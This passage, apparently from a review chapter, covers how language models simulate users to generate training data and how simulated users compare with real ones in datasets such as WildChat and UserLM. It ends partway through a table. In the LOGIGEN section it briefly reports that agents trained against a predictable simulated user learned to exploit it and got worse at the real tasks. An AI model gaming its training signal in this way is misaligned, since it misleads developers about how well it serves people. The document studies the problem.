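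To test the data, Ding and colleagues trained a LLaMA model on it and had ChatGPT score answers to a set of questions, most of them written by GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, their model averaged 9.02, Vicuna 8.96 and Baize 8.57. The lead over Vicuna is tiny compared with the standard deviation of individual scores, which was nearly a point, and ChatGPT had also written the training data. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models can recognise true statements, their model and Vicuna both scored 54 per cent.

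A model trained on OpenAssistant's volunteer conversations scored 8.47. However, it started from Pythia, a different base model, and the other Pythia-based model in the comparison also did poorly, so the test can't show whether ChatGPT's conversations make better training data than people's.

### What people still contributed

Baize's seed questions came from people who wanted to know the answers, although ChatGPT invented everything that followed. The mix of questions was unusual, with half about programming, and people may ask strangers on a public site different things than they would ask an assistant in private.

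UltraChat contains no questions from human users. Its human-made material consists of Wikidata entries, the selection of topics on Wikipedia, the web texts, and the researchers' prompts and categories. This made it easy to cover many subjects evenly, but as in M2M, requests nobody had anticipated couldn't appear.

Both collections also depended indirectly on OpenAI's trainers, whose conversations and rankings had taught ChatGPT to answer as it did.

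### Why developers switched

Cost was an obvious reason. Baize's $100 comes to less than a tenth of a cent per conversation. Wen and colleagues had paid crowdworkers about 59 cents for each of their restaurant conversations, more than 600 times as much, though theirs came with dialogue-state labels. The $100 also excludes what OpenAI had spent developing ChatGPT.

Separate requests for each message cost more. According to Yang and colleagues, Baize needs one request per conversation, while UltraChat needs 2n for a conversation with n exchanges. Each request must also include the conversation so far. If all messages are the same length, the amount of earlier text the models have to read is

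0 + 1 + 2 + … + (2n − 1) = n(2n − 1) messages.

UltraChat's two ChatGPT instances take turns, and each rereads the conversation so far before writing its next message. For four exchanges, they reread the equivalent of 28 messages to write eight. UltraChat's conversations are also about five times as long as Baize's. The fuller replies added to developers' costs, but paying crowdworkers to write at that length would have cost far more.

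A program can also request thousands of conversations at once, so generating them is much faster than collecting live chats, which took Braunschweiler and colleagues months.

Generated conversations can come with labels, as they did in M2M, but a language model doesn't always write the type of message the developer planned. In *Multi-Document Grounded Multi-Turn Synthetic Dialog Generation*, Lee, Gunasekara and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to write particular types of user question, such as comparisons. When they gave it three examples of a type, only 5 per cent of its questions matched. When they instead had it reason through the source document first, more than 90 per cent did.

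Xu and colleagues also warn that the shared conversations used to train Vicuna could contain sensitive personal information, and that the people who wrote them might own the copyright. Self-chat avoids most of these problems if the seed questions have a suitable licence. They acknowledge that the shared conversations were of high quality, since people tend to share answers they like. User messages were also much longer in the shared conversations, averaging 76 tokens by Yang and colleagues' count, compared with 16 in Baize's Quora data and 29 in UltraChat's questions about the world. Real users probably paste in documents and code, which the Quora and UltraChat questions don't call for.

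The last reason was access to a strong model. ChatGPT was available only through OpenAI's interface, and there were few public conversations of similar quality to train on. By training on ChatGPT's output, a small team could copy some of its abilities and some of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. When asked what poison to use on a neighbour's dog, Alpaca named one, while Baize refused. Xu and colleagues credit this partly to Baize's imitation of ChatGPT and partly to their instruction to the finished model to decline unethical requests. Other developers soon used Baize's conversations too, including those of Falcon-40B-Instruct, which in June 2023 was the top open model on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

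### RefGPT: the problem of invented facts

Yang and colleagues object that self-chat is full of false statements. A seed question provides a topic but no information, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training and fabricates details when that is not enough. Their method, RefGPT, puts a reference text into the prompt and instructs the model to base the conversation on it.

They tested this with 1,000 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4 wrote a question about each passage, and GPT-3.5 Turbo then used each of three methods to generate a conversation on the same subject. Two people checked 50 conversations per method against the passages, and GPT-4 checked all of them the same way.

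| Method | No factual errors, according to people | No factual errors, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 54% | 50.2% |
| Baize's self-chat | 50% | 47.2% |
| RefGPT | 98% | 97.5% |

Only one of the methods compared gave the model a text to work from. The comparison is also strict, because a single error fails the whole conversation. The figures show that the model followed a text reliably when it had one. They don't show that half of Baize's published conversations contain errors, because questions about details in Wikipedia are probably harder to answer without a text than Baize's usual questions about apps and code.

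RefGPT also gives the developer more control. A template sets the number of exchanges and the length of every message, and it can specify that the user asks "in a young person's tone" or wants an example from daily life. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce 100,000 conversations from encyclopedia articles and 76,000 from program code. In some of the coding conversations, GPT-4 put a bug into working code, then wrote a dialogue in which the user presents the broken version and the assistant repairs it, using the original as a guide.

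The reference text limits the user's questions as well as the assistant's answers. If every question comes from an article, the article nearly always contains the answer, so the dialogues include few examples of the assistant admitting that it doesn't know. Yang and colleagues narrowed the range of questions further by dropping articles whose subjects GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't recognise.

Lee and colleagues dealt with the first problem by including questions that the documents couldn't answer, and user messages that corrected a misunderstanding. Seven annotators judged 73.1 per cent of the resulting answers correct, well below RefGPT's score, although the model was different and the questions were harder. Two models trained on the data still mostly did better on human-written tests than the same models trained on human-written conversations. On one test that required searching for the right passages,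 one model's score for word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.142 to 0.225. But on a test with very short reference answers, the other model scored 0.811 when trained on human data and 0.669 when trained on the simulated data, probably because the human data had taught it to answer just as briefly. The comparisons cover only questions that had an answer in the documents.

### Simulated users in tool training

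By 2025, developers were generating conversations to teach assistants to use tools (other software, such as a booking database or a calendar), and the simulated user became one part of a larger simulation.

*APIGen-MT* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts with a task and the correct actions for completing it. A language model with a persona plays the user and reveals the details gradually, while GPT-4o plays the assistant. Each task gets up to three attempts, and software keeps only the conversations that reach the correct outcome. This makes the labels reliable, but it leaves out conversations that went wrong and never recovered. The simulated user may also drift from its instructions or let the assistant's replies influence it too much.

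The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a similar approach on a larger scale. Its *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a collection of more than 3,000 real tools and 20,000 invented ones. Models generated thousands of assistants with different sets of tools, tasks for each assistant, and personas for the users. Another model simulated the tools' responses, including occasional failures, and a judge discarded conversations that didn't meet the written criteria for the task. This produced tens of thousands of training examples. Moonshot says it didn't rely on real environments because of cost, complexity, privacy and limited access.

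Moonshot also acknowledges that simulations aren't fully accurate, and for programming tasks it added real environments that run the code. Some of those tasks came from problems people had reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so they began with a real need. The users in the tool conversations were still personas, with no similar real-world check.

The source of the user's goal varies widely. In *ToolMind Technical Report* (2025), software samples a chain of functions that could work together, and a model then invents a user who would want what those functions produce. This guarantees a usable task, but real people often want things that the available functions can't do. *K2-V2* (2025) has GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, play both a mathematics teacher and a student, with the teacher's messages as the user turns and the student's as the assistant turns. The assistant therefore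 learns to work through problems with a user who checks its steps, which most people who ask for help with mathematics can't do.

These methods can improve test results. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated user that keeps revising its request after seeing intermediate results. The report says Solar Open scored 60 on Tau²-Bench, a test of tool use, after training on simulated conversations alone and without reinforcement learning. But a language model also plays the customer in that test, so the score doesn't show how well the assistant would serve people.

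### Personas and rare conversations

A model given the same prompt repeatedly tends to write similar conversations, so developers use personas and scenarios to vary them. In Gody, Goudy and Tawfik's *ConvoGen* (2025), a Microsoft project, GPT-4o generates a group of characters with personalities, memories and relationships, and a situation that brings them together. Separate model instances then play the characters. Each new scenario can serve as an example for later ones, so the prompt keeps changing.

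Gody and colleagues also reused the personas from Persona-Chat, so their models can be compared fairly directly with the crowdworkers who originally played them. The crowdworkers wrote about 12 words per message, while the models wrote about 20 even when told to be brief. In other trials without that instruction, the models averaged between 54 and 96 words. The models also scored much higher on a measure of varied vocabulary, at 80 against the crowdworkers' 50, and changing the example each time raised their score only to 84. People chatting casually repeat common words, so a system trained on the models' more varied text may be poorly prepared for them.

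Varied characters may still follow the same few conversational patterns. Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, study this in mathematics tutoring and emotional support, where experts sometimes use uncommon strategies that matter a great deal to the person they are helping. Like M2M, their method plans the conversation before anything is worded, but a language model writes the words and the planner learns from real conversations, using a generative flow network. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours whichever plan earns the highest reward. A generative flow network learns to produce each plan x in proportion to its reward:

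P(x) = R(x) / (sum of the rewards of all possible plans).

If three tutoring plans had rewards of 6, 3 and 1, it would produce them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The reward depends on how closely a plan resembles real tutoring, so less common strategies still appear.

The team measured how much of the range of real tutoring each method covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. A separate set of real conversations scored 0.96. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.09 when it wrote conversations directly from examples and scenarios, and 0.57 when it followed the new method's plans. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of planner scored 0.17. These results are strong evidence that fluent conversations can miss most of what tutors do, at least in the features the team chose to measure.

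The benefit for training is less clear. Asthana and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the generated conversations and tested them on real ones. Classifiers trained on the new method's conversations scored 0.65 at predicting whether a student's confusion was resolved, compared with 0.50 for direct generation and 0.79 for real data. At detecting when a session had gone off topic, they scored 0.50, barely above the 0.48 from always guessing the more common answer, while classifiers trained on real data scored 0.89. The researchers haven't yet trained an assistant this way. The planner also learned from 2,500 real tutoring sessions, so the method can only extend a human collection.

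### What developers disclose

Some developers make it possible to trace who wrote what. *K2-V2* names the models that played the teacher, the student and the tools, as well as the public datasets it drew on. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), NVIDIA promised to release its training recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute. It has since published a collection of the data used for the later stages of training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

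Other reports describe a method without the details needed to judge it. The *Kimi K2* report explains its tools at length but describes user simulation in only one sentence, about personas with different styles and preferences. It doesn't identify the model that played the users or explain how the personas were chosen.

Google DeepMind discloses even less about its open models. The instruction-tuning section of its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists what the team filtered out, including personal information, toxic outputs and duplicates, but not who or what wrote the conversations. The list includes "mistaken self-identification data", presumably examples in which the assistant gives the wrong name or maker. Text from other companies' chatbots would contain such mistakes, but ordinary web pages might too, so this is only a hint that other chatbots wrote some of the conversations.

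Disclosure can also vary between stages of a single model's training. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small NVIDIA model for spoken conversation and lists the datasets used for its reinforcement learning. But NVIDIA started from a version of Gemma 4 that Google had already trained to follow instructions. Readers can look up the conversations NVIDIA added, but not the ones Google used to first teach the model to act as an assistant.

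## Comparing simulated users with real ones: WildChat and UserLM

Developers who have a model write the user turns rarely check them against what real users write. Outside researchers had little real user data to check against until the release of WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots. Researchers have used WildChat to test simulated users and to train UserLM, a model that writes like a user instead of an assistant.

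### Free access in exchange for a transcript

The WildChat team put two chatbots on the website Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4, and let anyone use them without an account. In return, according to *WildChat* (2024), users explicitly agreed to let the team collect their transcripts anonymously. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) says the conversations took place between April 2023 and April 2024. They contain more than 2.5 million turns. About half of the turns are in English, and the next most common languages are Chinese and Russian.

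These users had their own reasons for writing, unlike MultiWOZ's crowdworkers, and they knew they were being recorded, unlike AT&T's callers. But they weren't a cross-section of the public. Ai2 warns that a chatbot on Hugging Face mostly attracts developers and others connected to IT, and that anonymity may encourage conversations people would avoid on a service that required registration. Researchers annotating 1,273 of the English conversations for a study described below declined to answer 128 of them because the content made them uncomfortable.

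Some of the traffic is hardly conversation. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found one prompt template, with small variations, in as many as 81,196 conversations, about a sixth of the English total. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025 but has huge unexplained spikes in daily use, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only its conversations from before September 2024. Both releases identify users only by a scrambled IP address, which makes it hard to follow one person over time.

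In the comparisons that rely on WildChat, then, "real users" are largely technical people who tried a free, anonymous chatbot in 2023 and 2024.

### Guessing the next message

In *Real or Robotic?*, the first large comparison, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave language models a person's opening message from WildChat and the chatbot's reply. Each model wrote what the person would say next, or predicted that the person would say nothing. The researchers could then compare this prediction with what the person actually did.

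Twelve people wrote 50 prompts for this task. Four often failed to produce usable output. Ivey and colleagues ran the other 46 with nine models on 2,000 English conversations, which produced 828,000 simulated messages. They then calculated the correlation between the simulated and real messages on each of 21 measures of vocabulary, sentence structure, meaning and style, such as length, spelling errors and politeness. A correlation of 1 for length would mean that the simulator wrote long messages in exactly the conversations where people did, and 0 would mean no relation.

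The correlations were low across the nine models, ranging from 0.08 to 0.11 for length and from 0.10 to 0.17 for politeness. The models did best at matching the type of request, at 0.26 to 0.30.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. The best prompt, which told the model to be brief and casual and not to thank ChatGPT, raised the correlation for length to 0.21. The worst told the model to imagine itself as an actor in an intricate play and then as a character in a novel set in the 1800s, and it lowered the correlation to 0.02.

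Ivey and colleagues then simulated replies in 100,000 English conversations to find out when simulation works. The simulated replies were closer to the real ones when the person's opening message was long, polite and free of typing errors, which is how chatbots tend to write. They were also closer for stories than for programming. Together, the conversation features the researchers measured explained only 12 per cent of the variation in overall similarity. The pattern is still worrying for anyone building a dataset, because role-playing simulators are less accurate for people who don't write like a model, and those are the people developers most need to simulate.

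The simulated messages may still have been realistic despite the low correlations. Twelve of the researchers tried the same task, and they matched the real users better than the models did on sentence structure, but not on vocabulary, meaning or style. This comparison used only 293 human-written messages, but the result makes sense. After seeing a list of trains, Ines might have asked about changes, asked about the price or left, and a stranger couldn't have known which.

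That excuse doesn't apply to how the models handled the ends of conversations. They kept the conversation going between 87 and 99 per cent of the time, whether or not the real person had stopped. The researchers scored 0.60 and the best model 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching real endings and penalises false alarms.

### UserLM: reversing the roles

Naous and colleagues suspected that assistant models were the wrong starting point for simulating users. Developers train these models to give complete, tidy and cooperative answers, whereas users tend to type as little as they can and add details later. They therefore trained a user simulator, UserLM, on WildChat in four steps.

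1. **Infer a general intent.** GPT-4o reads a whole conversation and summarises what the user wanted, without the details. A simulator with no intent can't be steered towards a task, and one with a fully detailed intent just repeats it.
2. **Reverse the roles.** Each conversation becomes a series of examples. The input is the intent and the conversation so far, and the target is the user's next message.
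3. **Train on the user turns.** The larger version of UserLM began as Llama 3 8B, a base model, and trained on about a million examples from 343,951 conversations. The group kept all of a user's conversations together, so nobody appeared in both the training and the test data.
4. **Learn when to stop.** After the assistant's last reply, the target is a special marker that means the user has left.

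If the assistant had confirmed the 8:02, Ines's conversation would have produced five examples, one for each of her four messages and one for her leaving the conversation. The intent would probably have been to find a train to the city on a Thursday morning. It would not have included her father's walking frame, because she never mentioned him.

In the first step, GPT-4o reads the whole conversation, so its summary can reveal later topics to the simulated user too early. In one of the examples that Naous and colleagues wrote for GPT-4o to imitate, the user first asks whether a drug causes weight gain and only later asks how much weight they could lose by cutting out sugar, but the summary already mentions strategies for losing weight.

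*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly such hindsight can distort a simulator's results. In its example, a shop's assistant can recommend a good item, which customers buy 80 per cent of the time, or a poor one, which they buy 20 per cent of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations ended in a sale. A simulator is then trained on those records with the outcome included in its instructions. If a new assistant always recommends the good item, real customers would buy 80 per cent of the time, but the simulated ones still buy 50 per cent of the time. UserLM's general intents should reveal less about the outcome than a label such as "made a purchase". Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend giving the simulator only facts settled before the conversation began, or updating its state turn by turn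 from what has happened so far.

### Perplexity and other tests

To measure how well UserLM had learned to predict real users, Naous and colleagues used perplexity. For a text of N tokens, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | everything before xᵢ) ),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

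Given the user's intent, UserLM had a perplexity of 4.33 on WildChat users it hadn't trained on, compared with 21.40 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, an assistant Meta made from the same base model. Some of that advantage comes from UserLM's training on other WildChat conversations, so the results on PRISM, a separate collection of people's conversations with chatbots, are more convincing: 7.42 for UserLM and 36.29 for the assistant.

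Perplexity measures how well a model predicts messages that people wrote, so the group added tests of what the model writes itself once its own earlier messages are part of the conversation. One test measured variety as the share of words that pairs of opening messages didn't have in common. In another, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer, and the simulated user failed if it supplied one.

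| Test | People | UserLM | GPT-4o playing a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique words in first turns | 94.01% | 94.55% | 74.42% |
| Words copied from the intent | 1.68% | 2.69% | 7.68% |
| Average rating as human-written by an AI detector | 90.15% | 80.21% | 3.31% |
| Matching the point where people stopped, out of 100 | – | 63.54 | 1.38 |
| Stayed in the user's role | – | 93.95% | 38.85% |
| Kept to the original request when offered something else | – | 94.65% | 70.95% |

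GPT-4o did this badly even though its prompt mentioned typing errors, laziness and spreading information over several turns. Evidently, the instructions didn't override its habits as an assistant. Such habits also interfered with training. When Naous and colleagues built UserLM from a model already trained as an assistant instead of a base model, it was worse at predicting what users would write, and its own writing was less like theirs.

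UserLM's opening messages differed from one another about as much as people's did, which is impressive, but they could still have differed in ways that people's messages don't.

### Does a harder user mean a more realistic one?

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 mathematics and short Python programming tasks to GPT-4o, with ten conversations per task. The assistant succeeded in 74.6 per cent of conversations when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but in only 57.4 per cent when UserLM did. They take this as confirmation that assistants struggle under more realistic conditions.

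It may be, but nobody gave the same tasks to people, so there is no human success rate to compare with either figure. A simulator can also make an assistant fail by being a bad simulator, and the detailed results suggest that this happened in part:

| | GPT-4o playing the user | UserLM |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: task information the user conveyed | 97.1% | 76.5% |
| Mathematics: assistant's success | 85% | 46% |
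| Programming: task information the user conveyed | 79.1% | 76.6% |
| Programming: assistant's success | 70% | 63% |

Every fact in the mathematics problems was needed for the answer, so an assistant could not work out how many apples were left if the simulated user never mentioned how many there were to begin with. In programming, where the two simulators conveyed similar amounts of information, success fell by only seven points. Judging from the averages, mathematics made up a little under a third of the tasks but caused roughly 70 per cent of the overall drop.

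Unlike UserLM, a person with a real mathematics problem needs the answer. So although they may also leave out a fact at first, they will probably notice that the answer is wrong and supply the missing fact.

Naous and colleagues discarded any UserLM message of more than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem and they wanted to study conversations in which the user didn't. They also stopped UserLM from ending the conversation or beginning a message with "I", "You" or "Here". These restrictions compensated for the noisy output of a small model, but real users often paste in a whole problem at once. UserLM also invented extra demands, such as a ban on Python's built-in `min` and `max` functions, in 44 per cent of conversations, compared with 1 per cent for GPT-4o. Real users add demands too, but it is unknown whether they do so as often or add the same ones.

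Some of the drop probably reflects realistic behaviour, since UserLM varied its wording and pace much more than GPT-4o did. But the 17-point difference doesn't measure how much real users would lower an assistant's success.

### Customer service with people in the user's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing human figure for a different kind of task. In the τ-bench test, an assistant handles airline and online shopping requests, such as changing a flight or returning an order, and a language model plays the customer. The researchers replaced that model with 451 people recruited through Prolific. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks, all with the same assistant, which ran on GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested 31 simulators.

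The assistant succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, and succeeded 77.8 per cent of the time with the most helpful of them. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". A company that tested its assistant only on simulated customers could overestimate how often it would succeed with real ones.

By contrast, the assistant did worse with UserLM and three other models trained to imitate people than it did with people. These lower success rates were not a sign of greater realism. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behaviour, task success and ratings of the assistant, different groups of people scored 92.7 against one another, the best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) scored 76.0, and UserLM scored 62.0. UserLM sometimes took the assistant's role, opening with "Hi, I'm a customer service agent". Zhou and colleagues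 attribute the low success rates to these models' difficulty in following complicated role-playing instructions. That fits UserLM's training, in which the user's intent was given as a short summary, never as a page of booking details.

The human participants were also acting out assigned tasks, as MultiWOZ's crowdworkers had, and real customers might be more impatient or more persistent. The benchmark counts a conversation as successful only if the database ends up in exactly the expected state, but people judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed this check to have been successful. This makes 63.6 per cent a poor estimate of customer satisfaction, but it doesn't undermine the comparison between people and simulators, since the same check applied to both.

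### Comparing whole populations

Ivey and colleagues matched simulated messages to real ones one by one, which penalises a simulator for failing to guess things it could not know about the user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the behaviour of simulated and real users as groups. It tests 24 simulators, using the goals behind 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat.

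A language model first described how the user behaved in each conversation, including what they asked for, how they reacted to answers, how much background they gave and what tone they took. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c, Q(c) is the share of simulated ones and M(c) is the average of the two, the gap is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

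JS = ½ Σ P(c) log [P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / M(c)].

The measure is 0 when the two groups show every kind of behaviour equally often, and it increases as those frequencies differ more. Mehri and colleagues also compared the real users with other WildChat users who had similar goals, to find out how large a difference to expect by chance.

| Compared with real WildChat users | Coding | Writing |
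|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.427 | 0.613 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, chosen at random for each conversation | 0.226 | 0.459 |

Real users resembled one another much more closely than any simulator resembled them. UserLM came closest for writing, but Mehri and colleagues caution that its training data overlaps with the test conversations. The strong results for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 complicate a claim by Naous and colleagues, based on a few older models, that better assistants make worse simulators. In the newer comparisons, greater capability helps in some model families and not in others.

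Mixing two simulators helped when they behaved differently. This suggests that each one covers only part of the user distribution, and that a developer who uses a single model to play every user misses variety they could add at no extra cost.

The gap may be somewhat overstated because the real and simulated users talked to different assistants. WildChat's users talked to OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B, a much newer model that presumably gave them less to complain about. Comparing real users with other real users doesn't correct for this, since they all had the older assistants. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem by giving people and simulators the same assistant.

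### Polite, wordy and hard to annoy

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each conversation stayed on one task for at least four user turns, and the tasks ranged from song-writing to questions about diabetes. The results agree with those of Zhou and colleagues on most of the ways simulated users differ from people.

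| Behaviour | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages to customer service | 29.0% | GPT-4o: 1.0% |
| Polite messages to customer service | 15.3% | GPT-4o: 49.0% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o: 14.6%; UserLM: 3.0% |
| Details such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | UserLM: 4.8 |
| Messages that switch to a new approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o: 19.1% |
| Words the user writes in a whole chatbot conversation | 150 | Role-playing simulators: 309 to 2,102; UserLM: 90 |

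Politeness is the most obvious difference. Mehri and colleagues found that even Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest matches, added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users left out, and did not reproduce their terse orders.

Role-playing simulators write too much, while UserLM writes too little, perhaps because Liu and colleagues kept the 25-word limit its makers recommend.

*Simulated users give information too early.* A simulated customer may open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date of purchase. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with a more typical human opening, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". Finding out what is missing is a large part of customer service, and an assistant that receives everything at once never has to do it.

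*Simulated users rarely express frustration.* When something goes wrong, simulated customers tend to politely suggest another approach, whereas a person may write "This is ridiculous". In the chatbot conversations, simulated users gave far more praise than real ones and often expressed joy. These measurements are rough because Zhou and colleagues counted emotional words and phrases in all messages, not only those that followed a mistake.

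The last two differences probably matter most for training data. A simulator playing Ines might explain the walking frame in its first message and thank the assistant for any train it suggests, so her "no good" would never appear. To find out how much this harms an assistant trained on such conversations, researchers would need to have people use the finished assistant.

More detailed instructions don't reliably fix the problem. Liu and colleagues replaced a generic persona, "a human user", with one written for the task, such as a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes. The simulated users then talked about themselves even more. GPT-5.2 went from 58.0 to 91.5 on a scale where 0 means the simulated users revealed the same kinds of personal information as real users and 100 means no overlap. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the prompt for GPT-5 mini to counteract the differences they had found.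 Some habits improved, but its overall score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Evidence in the simulators' favour

A single simulated conversation can be convincing. *LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024) gives a model a persona and a goal and has it talk to a chatbot. People who compared the results with real conversations often couldn't tell them apart, which counters the complaint that simulated users are obviously artificial. This is consistent with the gaps found in 2026, because one polite customer gives a reader no reason for suspicion, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly all the customers are polite. Liu and colleagues object to judging realism one dialogue at a time for the same reason.

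Real users are not always more varied than simulated ones. About one in six English conversations in the original WildChat used the same template. In the conversations that Liu and colleagues selected by hand, people scored 59.0 on a measure of varied vocabulary, while the role-playing simulators scored between 112 and 153. UserLM scored only 21.4, which is surprising because its opening messages were varied, and suggests that it repeats itself as a conversation goes on. A large vocabulary isn't the same as a wide range of behaviour, but a developer who wants many different topics and wordings may get more from well-chosen personas than from a random sample of logs. The logs are better evidence of how often each kind of request occurs, at least among the people who used that chatbot.

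In the coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro also reproduced some difficult user behaviour, asking for alternatives, rejecting proposed solutions and pointing out errors about as often as real users did. These are value signals of a sort, although they come from a model's predictions of what a user would reject rather than from a real person's objections.

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for quick, repeatable comparisons between assistants. They advise running the full set of tasks with simulated users, having people complete a smaller set that includes both easy and hard tasks, and checking whether the assistants rank in the same order. Bordes and colleagues defended their simulated restaurant bookings on similar grounds in 2016.

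## Training assistants on simulated users and testing them on people

An unrealistic simulated user might still be useful for training an assistant. Testing this requires training assistants with different simulators and having people compare them. Suh and colleagues did this in May 2026. They changed only the simulated user, so any difference between the trained assistants must come from the simulator.

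### One assistant, four simulators

Every assistant in the main experiment started as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Suh and colleagues trained a separate copy against each of four simulators, using the same judges, scoring instructions and training algorithm. They built all four simulators from a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and gave each a summary of what a WildChat user had wanted.

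The simplest simulator wrote every user message itself. Its prompt, taken from Wu and colleagues, already included instructions to make vague requests, make occasional mistakes and put in little effort. The second used the same prompt but began each conversation with the real person's first message. The third kept the real openings and added personas, such as an impatient user who answers questions with "just guess" and a careless one who misspells about one word in five. The fourth also began with real opening messages, but it was trained, much as UserLM was, on the user turns of about 269,000 English WildChat conversations.

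For each request, the assistant held five conversations with its simulator. The judges scored each conversation, and training favoured the replies in those that scored higher. One run took about 100,000 simulated conversations and three days on eight graphics processors, six of which ran the simulator and the judges.

### Why a predictable user is a problem

During training, the simulated user is the assistant's environment, because each user message sets up the next situation the assistant faces. If oₜ is the conversation up to the user's t-th message and aₜ is the assistant's reply, the next situation comes from the distribution

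oₜ₊₁ ~ P_user( · | oₜ, aₜ).

A role-playing model produces a narrow range of user messages, so the assistant gets little practice with ones like Ines's "no good". The assistant may also overfit by learning phrasings that reliably get good responses from this one simulator, which raises its training scores without making it better with anyone else.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) directly tests how a simulated user's predictability affects training. The model playing the user ran at one of two settings of temperature, which controls how random its choices are. Agents trained with the nearly deterministic user learned to exploit its predictable behavior and got worse at the actual tasks, while agents trained with the more random user maintained their performance.

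Small errors in a simulator can also build up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far an assistant's total reward with real users, J_real, can differ from its reward with simulated ones, J_sim:

|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) δᵢ, for i = 0 to H − 1.

H is the number of turns, R_max is the largest possible reward per turn, and δᵢ measures how much the simulator's behaviour differs from a real user's at turn i. The factor H − i accounts for the effect an early error can have on every later turn. If the error is the same size at each turn, the sum is 15δ for five turns and 55δ for ten, so doubling the length almost quadruples the limit. The limit is a worst case, and real conversations can recover, for instance when a user repeats the original request.

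### What 283 people preferred

Suh and colleagues recruited 283 people through Prolific to work on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list, such as learning a new language as an adult, and answered a few questions about it so that they had a specific idea in mind. They then wrote to two unnamed assistants at once and saw the replies side by side. After each turn they picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply. Each participant completed at least five turns.

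The study compared three assistants: the original model, one trained with the plainest role-playing simulator, and one trained with the learned simulator. At least 90 people judged each pair. Ties count as half a win.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, against the original | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained on the learned simulator, against the original | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
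| Trained on the learned simulator, against trained on role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Role-play training produced no detectable improvement, although the interval includes a small gain or loss. Training on the learned simulator produced a real but modest improvement, since people still preferred the original model's reply about four times in ten. The three results are also consistent with each other. The formula for preference data, applied to the first two win rates, predicts 57.5 per cent for the third comparison, almost exactly the rate found with a separate group of participants.

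In their explanations, participants often said that the assistant trained on the learned simulator gave personal replies that were attentive to context, though some found them too long or too literary. They said the assistant trained on role-play produced complete, well-organised drafts, but they often found its replies stiff and full of bullet points.

In the side-by-side format, both assistants replied to the same shared conversation, so nobody had a whole conversation with either one. The format may also undervalue clarifying questions, which help only in later turns.

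With the simulator it was trained on, the role-play-trained assistant's average score from the judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, almost matching the 88.7 of the assistant trained on the learned simulator. When both talked to the learned simulator instead, the role-play-trained assistant scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. A developer who tested the role-play-trained assistant only with its training simulator would have seen a 20-point improvement that participants couldn't detect.

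### WildBench: separating the ingredients

The human study can't show which feature of the learned simulator helped, because that simulator differed from the other in both its opening messages, which were real, and its later messages, which were more realistic. For a finer comparison, Suh and colleagues used WildBench, a test built from 1,024 conversations that the WildChat team left out of its public release. The assistant receives a real conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three models that had not served as judges in training check the reply against a list of about 11 requirements written for that conversation. WildBench rankings agree closely with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

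| Training | Requirements met | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|
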